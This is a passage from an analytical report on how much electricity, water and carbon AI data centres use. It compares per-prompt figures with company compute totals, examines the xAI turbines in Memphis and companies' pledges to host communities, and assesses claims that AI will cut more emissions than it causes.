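In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) model a median request that uses 0.297 watt-hours, close to the company figures. But the mean is 0.797 watt-hours, and the heaviest tenth of requests use about 60% of the energy. The researchers also allow for software that turns one message into several calls to a model. A university that multiplied a typical figure by the number of messages its staff and students sent would underestimate its electricity use by a factor of about 3.4 today, and about 15 in their scenario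 for 2030. These factors depend on an assumed mix of tasks, so they illustrate the size of the problem rather than measure it. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Microsoft researchers estimate a median of 0.31 watt-hours and also warn that long outputs can take a disproportionate share of the energy.

The highest energy figures per prompt come from coding agents, which plan, write and run code with little supervision. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published by The Climate Brink, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his own logs from Anthropic's Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 model calls. He estimates that they used about 170 kilowatt-hours, or 150 watt-hours per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290. At the published rates for chat, the same prompts would have used about 0.3 kilowatt-hours.

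About 96% of the tokens in Hausfather's logs came from the agent re-reading its own earlier work, and no outsider knows how much energy that takes. He is also a heavy user. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) used a similar method and estimated that a median session used 41 watt-hours, compared with about 600 for Hausfather's. Even 41 watt-hours is more than 100 times Altman's figure for an average query.

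### From one query to 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI said ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. Garland and Heneghan cite usage data of about 26 messages a week per user that year. At that rate, the traffic would come from about 670 million weekly users, which is plausible given that ChatGPT had roughly a billion by June 2026, according to Ostrovsky.

At 0.34 watt-hours each, 2.5 billion prompts use 850 megawatt-hours a day. Spread over 24 hours, that is an average of about 35 megawatts.

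In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), puts the company's total compute at 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. At Altman's figure, ChatGPT's prompts would account for about 2% of the 2025 figure. But Altman wrote in June, and OpenAI's compute tripled over the year. If Friar's figures are for the end of each year and growth was steady, OpenAI had about 1.1 gigawatts in mid-2025, and the share was about 3%.

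Friar's number is also a capacity, and machines rarely run at full power. Garland and Heneghan assume that servers answering prompts draw 70% of their maximum. At that rate, 1.9 gigawatts of capacity would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, and the 35 megawatts would still be under 3% of that.

Altman's figure could be correct despite the gap. ChatGPT prompts alone would fill 1.9 gigawatts only if the average prompt used about 18 watt-hours, more than fifty times what he stated. No credible estimate for ordinary chat comes near that, so OpenAI must use most of its compute for other things. Friar mentions training as well as serving, and the company also sells businesses access to its models and runs coding agents. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs take less than a quarter of OpenAI's research and development compute, and that much of the rest goes to experiments and unreleased models.

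Outsiders cannot divide the remaining capacity among these uses, and they cannot tell whether Altman's "average" is a mean or whether it includes agents. Suppose that 1% of the 2.5 billion prompts were agent tasks using 150 watt-hours each. Those 25 million tasks would draw about 156 megawatts, more than four times as much as all the other prompts combined, but the median energy per prompt would hardly change. The total would still be only a tenth of 1.9 gigawatts.

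Friar's figure is therefore a better guide to OpenAI's electricity use than Altman's. At 70% of full power, 1.9 gigawatts of capacity would use about 11.7 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a quarter of what Google used in 2025. Friar published the figure to show investors and customers how closely revenue had followed compute. She did not say whether it covers only the chips or the whole data centre, including cooling.

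The same test is harder to apply to Google, which publishes its total electricity use but not the number of Gemini prompts. Five billion prompts a day, each using the median amount of energy, would account for about 1% of the 43.6 terawatt-hours Google used in 2025.

### What the figures got right

The best-known early estimate, published by Alex de Vries in 2023, was about 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT request. It relied on rough assumptions about hardware, and newer work supports the companies' much lower figures. Bahi adjusted published estimates to a common boundary and found that five of them, for the default models of ChatGPT or Gemini or for a generic large system, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. Three of the five were modelled by different groups outside the companies. Llopis-Garcia used measurements of models that anyone can download, and the resulting estimates for medium-sized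 models are even lower than most published figures.

Altman's and Google's numbers are therefore probably about right for a short chat. This matters to people who feel guilty about asking a chatbot a question. Ostrovsky calculates that an average American household would need to send more than 400 messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use.

The correction is smaller than some supporters suggest. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, David Mytton, who writes about data-centre energy, described Altman's figure as several orders of magnitude below most estimates in the media and academia. De Vries's estimate was about nine times Altman's, or roughly one order of magnitude higher.

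Chat figures mislead when readers use them to judge AI as a whole, and the companies' comparisons make this easy to do. Altman compared a query to an oven running for a little over a second, and Google compared a prompt to nine seconds of television. Hausfather accepts the chat figures but considers them "increasingly divorced from how AI is actually being used today". Efficiency gains don't show that AI's total footprint is small either, since OpenAI's compute grew more than ninefold in the two years to 2025. A developer that publishes only its energy per chat prompt would score badly on the selective disclosure measure, because it leaves out nearly all of the estimated damage.

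Google's figure is easier to defend than Altman's because Google's paper states what the measurement leaves out. The weak point of Google's figure is the water comparison. Altman's figure could be equally sound, but he has given readers no way to check it.

### What would make a figure reproducible

Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported in September that no AI company had published a comparison of its models' energy use. Researchers at the Sustainable AI Group had just released their own estimates for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the group's chief executive, Boris Gamazaychikov, hoped that any developer who disagreed would "prove it with some actual data". The group needs such data because its estimates depend on assumptions. Its *CLEER Dashboard*, for example, assumes by default that cooling and other overheads add 45% to the machines' electricity use, whereas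 Google reports 9% for its own sites. Using 45% instead of 9% raises an energy estimate by a third.

To let others reproduce a per-prompt figure, a developer would have to publish:

- the total electricity used to answer prompts over a stated period, and the number of prompts, so that anyone can calculate the mean
- the median as well, and the share of energy that the heaviest 10% of prompts use
- what counts as a prompt, how many model calls an average prompt sets off, and how many fresh, re-read and generated tokens it involves, for each model
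- the electricity used by chips, host machines, idle capacity and cooling
- water consumed on site and at power plants, and both location-based and market-based emissions
- the electricity used for training, research and other products, so that the parts add up to the company's total.

Google already has the total energy and total prompts for each model, because its method divides one by the other. It might reasonably refuse to publish token counts and energy use for each model, since these would show competitors what the model costs to run. Totals across all models would reveal much less, and OpenAI has already published its prompt count. A developer could also show the detailed logs to a reviewer in confidence and publish only the totals. Ernst & Young already reviews Alphabet's electricity use, so Alphabet could ask it to review Gemini's electricity use and prompt count too.

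## What can outsiders find out without the company's help?

Even if a developer publishes no totals, outsiders can use satellite photographs, generator licences and utilities' plans for the extra load to estimate how much power the data centres it uses could draw. It is harder to find out how much power a site actually draws and which company's work it serves.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

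Almost all the electricity that enters a server comes out as heat, so a data centre needs enough cooling to match its computing. Much of the cooling equipment is on the roof or beside the building, where it appears in satellite images. Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of very large AI data centres, counts the cooling units in these images, measures their fans and estimates how much heat units of that size can remove.

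Suppose an image shows 200 cooling units, and analysts estimate that each can remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, or 300 megawatts in all. If the designers fitted a fifth more cooling than the servers need, the servers can draw 250 megawatts, and the whole site perhaps 275 including cooling and other overheads. But if each unit removes only 1.1 megawatts, the site's total is about 200. Building permits sometimes name the cooling model, which removes much of this uncertainty. Air permits list the backup diesel generators, which owners usually size to carry most of the load in a power cut.

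These estimates are most useful for detecting large exaggerations. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, a data centre that his company xAI was building in the Memphis area, was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that the site had about 350 megawatts of cooling capacity. Misjudging the size of the cooling fans could not easily explain a gap of almost three to one. If Musk had claimed 400 megawatts, the images could not have shown whether he was exaggerating.

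Owners seldom publish the power use of individual data centres, so analysts can rarely check their estimates against measured figures. Meta is an exception, because its yearly data lists electricity use by data-centre location. Analysts who estimate power use from satellite images could test their methods on Meta's sites first.

National estimates add up uncertain figures for many sites. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues' *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) estimates that 403 very large facilities emitted more than 52 million tons of carbon dioxide in a year. According to the climate journalist Emily Atkin, what appears to be the final version came out in November 2026 with a much lower estimate, 31 million tonnes. LAist's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026) compares this to the emissions of Denmark.

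The assumed source of the electricity could explain most of a gap this size. Guidi and colleagues estimated that the sites' power was 52% more carbon-intensive than the US average. At the average rate, the same electricity would have emitted about 34 million tons. Atkin considers even 31 million a large undercount, because nobody outside the industry knows how many such sites exist or how much electricity they use. That is a reason to expect that the estimate leaves out some sites, but not a way to work out how many.

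### Permits, queues and chip sales

Permits and grid applications are official records of what companies plan to build. Techstrong's *Big Tech Was Green Until AI Needed a Few More Gigawatts* (2026) reports that companies had announced about 90 gigawatts of on-site generation for US data centres, and about 2 gigawatts of it was operating. One Texas project, GW Ranch, had a permit for 7.65 gigawatts of gas power and had built none of it. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned on-site gas power alone, almost twice Techstrong's total for all fuels. Counts of announced projects can differ this much because each compiler decides which projects are serious enough to include.

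Grid queues are an unreliable guide to what will be built, because developers often apply in several places for a project they will build once, and applying costs little. In August 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests for 474 gigawatts of new load, about 90% of it for data centres. In Ohio, the utility AEP persuaded regulators in 2025 to make new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. Its queue then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. A request that stays in the queue under such a rule is much better evidence that a company intends to build.

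Metered use is better evidence than any of these. Ireland publishes it for the whole sector, which used 7,663 gigawatt-hours in 2025, or 23% of the country's electricity. But the figure does not separate one company from another, or AI from other computing.

Outsiders can use chip sales to estimate the AI industry's total energy use. Alex de Vries-Gao, who made an early estimate of ChatGPT's energy use, works from the supply of AI chips and the power each chip draws. According to Particle.news' *AI’s 2025 Emissions May Match New York City*, he estimated that AI emitted between 32.6 and 79.7 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2025 and used between 312.5 and 764.6 billion litres of water. The top of each range is about 2.45 times the bottom, so the study probably multiplied a single uncertain electricity estimate by fixed rates for carbon and water. If so, better data on electricity use would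 narrow both ranges. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity would be about 8% of the 23 gigawatts that he thought AI worldwide could reach that year. Outsiders cannot confirm that share from sales data, because a chip sold to Microsoft may serve any of Microsoft's customers.

### The turbines in Memphis

In 2024 xAI, now part of SpaceX, turned an old appliance factory in South Memphis into a data centre called Colossus. The local grid could not supply power fast enough, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which generates the region's power, approved 150 megawatts for the site in November 2024. In January 2025 xAI applied for permits for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts.

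The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity working with residents, photographed the site from the air and in April 2025 reported 35 turbines with a combined capacity of about 422 megawatts. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running and that the company was storing the rest. The law centre then published thermal images showing 33 of the 35 giving off heat, which contradicted the mayor's statement, at least for the day of the flight.

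The images could not show how much gas the turbines were burning. By then xAI said it had about 200,000 chips at the site. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server and the cooling, they would need about 280 megawatts. Even with the full 150 megawatts from the grid, the turbines had to supply about 130 when all the chips were busy. Fifteen turbines could have done that, but so could 33 running well below full power. The law centre estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, enough to make the site one of the area's largest sources of smog-forming pollution, but that estimate depends partly on how close to full power they ran.

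The Shelby County Health Department took the view that the turbines needed no permit if they stayed for less than a year. It relied on an exemption for movable engines, which the law centre argued does not cover turbines big enough to power a town. xAI said it was complying with all applicable laws. In June 2025 the city tested the air and reported no dangerous levels of pollution, but critics pointed out that it had not measured ozone, the main harmful gas in smog. A month later the county granted a permit for 15 turbines, and local groups appealed.

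To power Colossus 2, xAI installed turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, which the state treated as temporary. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency restated that such turbines need permits in advance. Soon afterwards, the news outlet Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site and found more than a dozen turbines running without permits. Mississippi approved permits for 41 permanent turbines in March, and in April the civil rights organisation NAACP sued over 27 that it said xAI had operated illegally. The Trump administration has defended the data centres in court. In August, *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) reported that some of the turbines at the Memphis-area sites still lacked air permits.

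Outsiders learned a lot in this case. Aerial photographs showed how many turbines there were, thermal images showed that most were running, and public permit files showed which ones had permission. This took aircraft, lawyers and months of work, and the site was already famous.

### Whose conduct is a rented data centre?

In 2026 Anthropic began renting capacity at Colossus. Raimonde and Maxwell report that Anthropic pays billions of dollars for it. A spokesperson told them the company was engaging with community members and officials, including the mayor.

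The turbines' emissions belong in SpaceX's Scope 1, and Anthropic's share belongs in Anthropic's Scope 3, but they may not appear in either company's accounts for some time. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing eventually mentioned water scarcity as a risk but did not address emissions, and Anthropic had published no emissions figures by August.

Anthropic did not install the turbines, and xAI was running them long before Anthropic became a customer. If Anthropic had chosen another supplier, xAI might have used the chips itself or found another tenant. These are good reasons not to blame Anthropic for the missing permits, but weaker reasons to leave the site out of an assessment of the company. Anthropic chose this supplier when the permit dispute was already public, and its payments help make this site and others like it worth running.

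It helps to assign credit for clean power and blame for pollution by the same rule. A developer that takes credit for its landlord's wind farms, as OpenAI staff did with Microsoft's renewable energy, should also accept responsibility for a share of the exhaust from its landlord's turbines, in proportion to the computing it rents. Likewise, a critic who holds Anthropic responsible for its share of the exhaust at Memphis should credit it with any clean power that its other landlords buy.

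Outsiders can estimate the emissions of Colossus from the number of turbines and their ratings, but they can't work out Anthropic's share without the lease, which would show what fraction of the chips Anthropic uses and for which months.

### Promises to host communities

Opposition to data centres has led developers to promise that people living nearby will not pay for them. Microsoft announced its "Community-First AI Infrastructure" plan in January 2026, and OpenAI followed within days with its Stargate Community plan, which covers the large data centres its partners are building for it. In February Anthropic said it would pay for 100% of the grid upgrades its data centres need, as Heatmap's *Alabama Eyes Scrapping Utility Commission Election After Democrats’ Georgia Win* reports. It also promised to work towards adding new power generation to match its demand and, where it could not, to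 estimate and cover the effect on electricity prices. In March several companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed a similar pledge at the White House.

A data centre can raise other people's bills in at least three ways, and a company can keep its promise on one while breaking it on another.

1. **Wires.** The utility builds lines and substations to connect the site. If the connection agreement makes the company pay for them, this part of the promise is easy to confirm.

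2. **Power plants.** The utility builds a plant to serve the site and recovers the cost over decades. In Louisiana, Meta's contract with Entergy runs for 15 years, while gas plants usually last for 30 or more. Customers could be protected until the contract ends and exposed afterwards.

3. **Market prices.** Extra demand raises the price that everyone on a shared grid pays. Imagine a market of 100,000 megawatts in which a new 1,000-megawatt data centre pushes up the price of reserving capacity by $10 per megawatt per day, to $200. The data centre pays $73 million a year for its own capacity. Everyone else pays $365 million more than before.

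"Paying our own way" normally refers to the first two. Anthropic's promise to cover "demand-driven price effects" also extends to the third. This makes it the most ambitious of the pledges and the hardest to check, because checking it requires an estimate of what prices would have been without the data centre. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., has made such an estimate, attributing $9.3 billion of one year's capacity costs to data centres. Dividing that sum among individual companies would take further assumptions.

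| Promise | Records that would test it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pay all grid upgrade costs | Connection agreements; the utility's next rate case | The terms of the promise, with no sum attached |
| Anthropic: cover its effect on prices | A published estimate, and payments that a utility passes on to customers | Anthropic will work out the estimate with utilities and outside experts |
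| Anthropic: cut power use when the grid is strained | Hourly meter data for the days of highest demand | Heatmap reports a plan for such programmes |
| OpenAI: pay its own way so that prices do not rise | The power contract for each site | Michigan has approved one contract and kept parts of it secret |
| Microsoft: pay rates that cover the cost of serving it | Tariffs for very large customers in each state | Microsoft supported such a tariff in Wisconsin |

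The Michigan contract is for a 1.4-gigawatt Stargate site near Ann Arbor. In December 2025 the state's utility regulator approved the contract without the full hearing in which opponents can question witnesses. The utility, DTE, said the customer must pay for at least 80% of the capacity it reserved and that other customers would benefit. The state's attorney general challenged the decision, partly because outsiders could not read the terms. The contract names a subsidiary of the site's developer as the customer, so someone searching the regulator's files for OpenAI could miss it.

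Published tariffs are easier to check because their terms apply to every large customer. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, regulators approved a tariff in November 2025 requiring large new customers to pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60% of the generation. A data centre that reserves 1,000 megawatts and uses only 500 still pays for 600 megawatts of generation. If the utility had built plants for the full 1,000 and no one else wanted the power, other customers would have to pay for the remaining 400. A developer that had promised to pay the costs it causes could keep that promise by offering to pay for all 1,000 megawatts, and the contract would record it.

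Rate cases determine who paid, but slowly. A utility files one every few years, so a pledge from early 2026 may not be tested this way until 2028 or later. The utility's staff must also divide shared costs between classes of customer, which leaves much room for argument. A law could make the test stricter. Heatmap reports that the permitting bill the Senate passed in late 2026 includes a provision to protect ratepayers, and that senators briefly considered language exempting facilities that provide "information services".

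None of these records would show what happened in Memphis. A data centre that makes its own power from gas puts less strain on the grid, so its owner can truthfully say that it did little to raise local electricity bills, even though the neighbours breathe the exhaust. In its announcement, Anthropic also made direct commitments only for data centres that partners develop for it. Colossus is an existing site where Anthropic leases capacity, and for such sites the company said it was exploring further ways to address the effect on prices.

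### Water records

The best-known case of outsiders obtaining a data centre's water records took more than a year. In 2021 Google wanted to expand its data centres in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, and *The Oregonian* newspaper asked the city how much water they used. The city refused, calling the figure a trade secret. When the county's district attorney ordered it to release the records, the city sued the newspaper, and Google paid the city's legal costs. The city gave up and released the records in December 2022. They showed that Google used 355 million gallons in 2021, which was 29% of all the water the city supplied and nearly three times as much as Google had used five years earlier.

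Outsiders can now compare city water records with the figures Google publishes for each named data-centre location. These records measure the water delivered to the site, which corresponds to Google's withdrawal figure. Comparing them with its consumption figure would create a false discrepancy.

Many such records remain closed. Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before disclosing even the company's name, and the agreements may cover water and power demand. Officials sign because they want the investment and fear that the company will go elsewhere. A company may have a commercial reason to hide its plans while it is buying land, but that reason is much weaker once the site is running and residents want to know how much water is left for them. *AI infrastructure consumes far more water than tech companies report* (Kitson, 2026), a summary of reporting by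 *The Wall Street Journal*, describes the agreements as one cause of the public distrust that has helped to delay or cancel about $170 billion of data-centre projects since 2024.

A data centre's water bill, even when public, covers only the water used on site. Kitson notes that no law requires companies to report the water that power plants consume to generate their electricity, and that most leave it out. Outsiders can estimate this indirect use by multiplying a data centre's electricity use by the average water consumption of local power plants. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that for US data centres as a whole, indirect use has been about 12 times direct use.

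For Meta in 2024, that rule of thumb gives the right order of magnitude but misses almost half of the indirect water use the company estimated. Multiplying the water its sites consumed by 12, the national average, gives about 37 billion litres, against Meta's estimate of 72 billion. Meta uses little water on site for its size, which raises its ratio of indirect to on-site use, so outsiders should get a better estimate from electricity use than from on-site water use.

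Where a company uses water also matters more than its worldwide total. Kitson cites a report by Ceres, a sustainability group, which estimates that data centres use about 3% of the water consumed in the desert city of Phoenix, Arizona, and could use more than 20% by 2031. In its January plan, Microsoft promised to publish water use for each of its US data-centre regions, which would let cities compare the company's numbers with their own.

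### An estimate of OpenAI's emissions

On 3 December 2026 two organisations used an outside estimate to challenge OpenAI. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, and Leitmotiv, a European think tank, sent a complaint about the company to the Special Procedures of the UN Human Rights Council, a group of independent experts. Leitmotiv's *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's activities could cause emissions of 115.78 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2026 and 2030. The complaint explains how Leitmotiv produced the estimate.

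Leitmotiv's figure for OpenAI's emissions covers five years, but Leitmotiv equates it with the annual emissions of Norway and Ireland combined. The yearly average is about 23 million tonnes, a fifth of the two countries' annual total and slightly more than Microsoft reported for its latest year. *Lawyers challenge OpenAI with complaint to the UN Human Rights Council* (Woollacott, 2026) repeats the comparison, and a quick reader could easily take it to mean that OpenAI will emit as much each year as both countries combined.

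A forecast like Leitmotiv's depends mainly on how much capacity the company will use and how much carbon its electricity will emit. If all of the forecast total came from electricity at the US average of 369 grams per kilowatt-hour, OpenAI would have to draw an average of about 7.2 gigawatts over the five years. That could mean 2.5 gigawatts in 2026, rising to 12 in 2030. At the higher carbon intensity in the early estimate by Guidi and colleagues, the average would be 4.7 gigawatts. If the total includes emissions from making chips and buildings, both averages would be lower.

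OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, so the forecast assumes fast growth. The company's own plans are larger. Altman said in late 2025 that it had committed to about 30 gigawatts. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) wrote to ask him about four gas-powered projects in New Mexico, Texas and Ohio totalling 13 gigawatts. If all four ran 60% of the time at the emission rate of an efficient gas plant, they would release about 25 million tonnes a year. More than two-thirds of that capacity is in one SoftBank project, which may take years to build and serve other customers. The other three projects would release about 7 million tonnes a year.

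Leitmotiv is also a complainant and so has an interest in a high figure, but its total looks moderate beside these plans. Better Data Center Project made a comparable estimate of 32 million tonnes for Anthropic in 2028 alone, based on the company's announced compute deals. At the US average emissions rate, that would take almost 10 gigawatts running all year. Both estimates would be far too high if the AI boom slowed or the developers bought mostly new clean power. A forecast for 2030 would also be too high if it used today's grid emissions. In *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue* (Nowak and van Veen, 2026), the complainants cite International Energy Agency projections that data centres will use twice as much electricity by the end of the decade while their emissions rise by 70%. This implies that emissions per unit of electricity will fall by about 15%.

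The complaint asks the experts to clarify OpenAI's responsibilities on climate change and what it must tell the public. If they take up the case, they can send OpenAI an "allegation letter" asking for answers, but they cannot order it to reply or to cut emissions. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are not binding law, so Nowak and van Veen overstate their force by listing them among the standards that companies are "bound by". The complainants hope a favourable opinion would help later lawsuits. ClientEarth calls it a new tool for courtrooms around the world.

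OpenAI's public position on its emissions predates the complaint. In August a spokesperson told Raimonde and Maxwell that the company was working with its data-centre partners to prepare for California's disclosure law and had a sustainability steering committee. The spokesperson also pointed to the Stargate Community plan, whose promises to minimise water use and protect local ecosystems set no limit on emissions. To answer the complaint, OpenAI would need to disclose its yearly electricity use, how much of it comes from gas, and the capacity it expects to run by 2030. Anyone could then replace Leitmotiv's assumptions with those figures and recalculate the total.

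## Does evidence show that AI will cut more emissions than it causes?

Published evidence does not show that AI will help others cut more greenhouse gas than it emits, although Google, Microsoft and several forecasters say it will. Some AI tools save energy or fuel, but the few savings that researchers have measured well are small. The large figures are either forecasts or estimates that depend on untested assumptions about what people would have done without the tools.

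Google uses "avoided" for cuts in its own emissions, such as the 58 million tonnes it credits to efficient machines and clean power, and "enabled" for cuts by people who use its products. Other writers call both "avoided emissions".

### The largest claims

Google estimates that nine of its products enabled 41 million tonnes of emissions reductions in 2025. They include Google Earth, Nest thermostats, fuel-saving routes in Google Maps, and Waymo, a driverless taxi service owned by Google's parent company. Brandt describes the total as "roughly three times Google's own emissions", but that comparison uses the narrower ambition-based footprint. The total is about 2.2 times the emissions in the three scopes that Ernst & Young reviewed, or 1.3 times if electricity counts at the location-based rate. Ernst & Young did not review the 41 million tonne estimate.

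Google claimed cuts of 26 million tonnes from five products for 2024, so the rise to 41 million for 2025 partly reflects a longer list of products. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google executives, repeats the company's aim of enabling a billion tonnes of cuts a year by 2030. The 2025 figure is 4% of that. The paper also cites a 2025 study by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues, which estimated that AI could cut emissions in power, food and transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, or roughly 6 to 10% of what the world emits now.

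The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, makes a smaller, conditional claim. Its *AI and climate change* estimates that existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 if companies adopted them widely. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) reports that this is about 5% of energy-related emissions. The cut would be four times what the IEA expects all data centres to emit in its base case, and three times what they would emit if AI grew faster.

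The 1.4 billion tonnes figure comes from a scenario. In a passage quoted by the news site illuminem, the IEA warned that the effect "could be marginal" without the right conditions. A year later, the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reported that the energy sector was not yet taking full advantage of AI because firms lacked digital skills and data.

In the base case, data centres emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035, so adoption would have to deliver a quarter of the potential savings just to match them. But the IEA's data-centre figure leaves out emissions from making chips and buildings, as e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* points out. Alphabet's 2025 emissions from capital goods such as servers and buildings (plus a small amount from customers' devices) were 59% as large as those from the energy it bought, by the location-based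 method. If that ratio held for the whole industry, the 350 million would become about 560 million, and adoption would have to deliver 40% of the potential savings. Alphabet is building unusually fast, so 59% is probably too high for a typical year. The IEA's figure also covers all computing, not only AI, so the threshold for AI alone is lower.

### Checking the references behind 154 claims

Google's earlier forecast that AI could help cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030 began with the words "research shows". In *The AI Climate Hoax*, the energy analyst Joshi (2026) traced the figure to a 2021 blog post by the Boston Consulting Group, which had extrapolated it from its "experience with clients". The figure may be accurate, but it was not based on a study. By the time Joshi traced it, the press and some published papers had repeated it, and Google had used it again in an April 2025 policy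 roadmap for the European Union.

Joshi then checked a larger set of claims from eight sources, found by searching the internet for publications that media coverage often repeated: two chapters of the IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI, the Stern study, Google's 2025 environmental report, and four Microsoft documents. In September and October 2025, Joshi listed all 154 statements in them that an AI technology would reduce emissions. Joshi coded each by the type of AI and the strongest evidence cited, and reported separately on another 18 claims about adapting to climate change.

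Only 26% of the 154 claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. Another 29% cited company publications, and 8% cited news media, campaign groups, institutions or unpublished papers. Some of the cited sources gave no evidence. For example, the IEA's report said that AI tools could avoid up to half of the material wasted in construction, and cited a cost-estimating firm's website that offered no support for the figure.

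Of the claims, 150 concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as software that forecasts wind or reads satellite images. The other four concerned consumer generative AI (general-purpose tools like ChatGPT), and all came from a 2023 Microsoft "playbook". One of these was that an assistant helps programmers write code up to 55% faster, which is not a cut in emissions. Joshi found no case in which a consumer generative tool had led to a "material, verifiable and substantial" reduction.

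Campaign groups, including Beyond Fossil Fuels and Climate Action Against Disinformation, commissioned the analysis. Joshi published the coded spreadsheet, so anyone who suspects bias can recode the claims. Joshi acknowledges that the analysis examined written examples and did not test the mathematical models behind the forecasts. It also left out two relevant papers, one from 2019 and one that appeared after the analysis ended, and counted 17 claims as traditional although their exact type was unclear. Joshi also accepts that many of the examples include measured reductions.

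There are other reasons for caution. A claim without an academic reference may still be true, and a peer-reviewed paper may show only what a tool could save in a simulation. Half of the eight documents came from one company, so the percentages are a better description of those documents than of the industry. Counting claims also gives a vague sentence the same weight as an estimate of 3 million tonnes. Joshi's definition of traditional AI includes "narrow" generative systems, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, which raises the share of traditional claims.

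The analysis found that 74% of the claims cited no published academic paper, but others have overstated this result. Climate Action Against Disinformation's press release *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax* called those claims "unproven", and Global Warming is Real's *How Big Tech Greenwashes AI's Climate Benefits* (2026) reported that the analysis had found 74% of the claims to be a "hoax".

Joshi's distinction between generative and traditional AI matters more than these percentages. Joshi cites scenarios by Schneider Electric, an energy-technology company, in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. Society could keep software that forecasts wind and build fewer data centres for chatbots. David Rolnick, a computer scientist who co-founded Climate Change AI, has likewise argued that people can have useful climate tools without energy-intensive language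 models like ChatGPT.

The best argument for AI models that use a lot of energy is that they may speed up research into clean technology. Google's AI laboratory, for instance, is working with a fusion company on controlling the superheated gas inside a reactor. The IEA's scenario leaves out breakthroughs of this kind, so the emissions cuts could exceed 1.4 billion tonnes. But nobody can yet count the cuts from future discoveries, and data centres are already producing emissions.

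### What would people have done otherwise?

Among the nine products, Google's *AI for sustainability* gives separate figures for four:

| Product | Claimed cut in 2025 | What Google compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel-efficient routing in Maps | Over 3 million tonnes | The fuel needed for the fastest route |
| Solar API, which maps the solar potential of roofs | Over 1.3 million tonnes | The same buildings without solar panels |
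| Green Light, which advises cities on timing traffic lights | Over 13,000 tonnes | Traffic in the weeks before the change |
| Forecasts that help aircraft avoid forming contrails | About 3,000 tonnes | The cheapest flight routes, in a model |

These add up to about 4.3 million tonnes, a tenth of the total. Google Earth, Nest and the other three products must account for the rest. The company says that nobody has independently verified the claim for any of the four.

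Each comparison depends on a counterfactual baseline. For example, an invented navigation app suggests a fuel-saving route on 10 million trips. The suggested route uses 0.72 litres of petrol, compared with 0.80 for the fastest route. But some drivers would otherwise have taken a shorter, slower road they already knew, which uses 0.70 litres. Burning a litre of petrol emits about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

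| What drivers would have done without the app | Petrol per trip without the app | Effect of the app on emissions |
|---|---|---|
| All take the fastest route | 0.80 litres | 1,840 tonnes saved |
| Half take the fastest route, half their usual road | 0.75 litres | 690 tonnes saved |
| All take their usual road | 0.70 litres | 460 tonnes added |

The app and its records are the same in every row. If fewer than a fifth of the drivers would have taken the fastest route without it, the app adds emissions. Google's real feature probably saves fuel, because many people follow whatever route their phone shows them, and before this feature their phones usually showed the fastest one. But its logs record only what drivers did after they saw the suggestion.

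The baseline for the Solar API is less convincing. Google counts a building if someone looked it up through the tool and the owner obtained a solar permit within six months, then credits the tool with all the emissions the panels prevent. An installer who looks up a roof often has an interested customer already, so many of these panels would have gone up anyway. Joshi makes the same objection to the 2024 figure of 6 million tonnes. That figure probably covered the panels' whole lifetimes, since Google's *Methodology for enabled emissions reductions* explains that the company used yearly figures for the tool when it calculated its 2024 total. The later drop to 1.3 million does not mean that the tool became less useful.

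Even so, the Solar API is almost certainly worth running. Its computing emitted about 1,000 tonnes in 2024, which the tool would offset even if only one in a thousand of the tonnes it claims were additional. But for the 41 million tonnes to cover the 18.8 million that Google emits across the three scopes, at least 46% of them would have to be additional. Forest carbon projects, which also chose their own baselines, claimed over ten times what the evidence supported, and the same ratio would leave Google with less than 4 million tonnes. Google has a weaker motive to exaggerate than those projects did, because it does not sell its enabled reductions as credits.

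### Rebound effects and double counting

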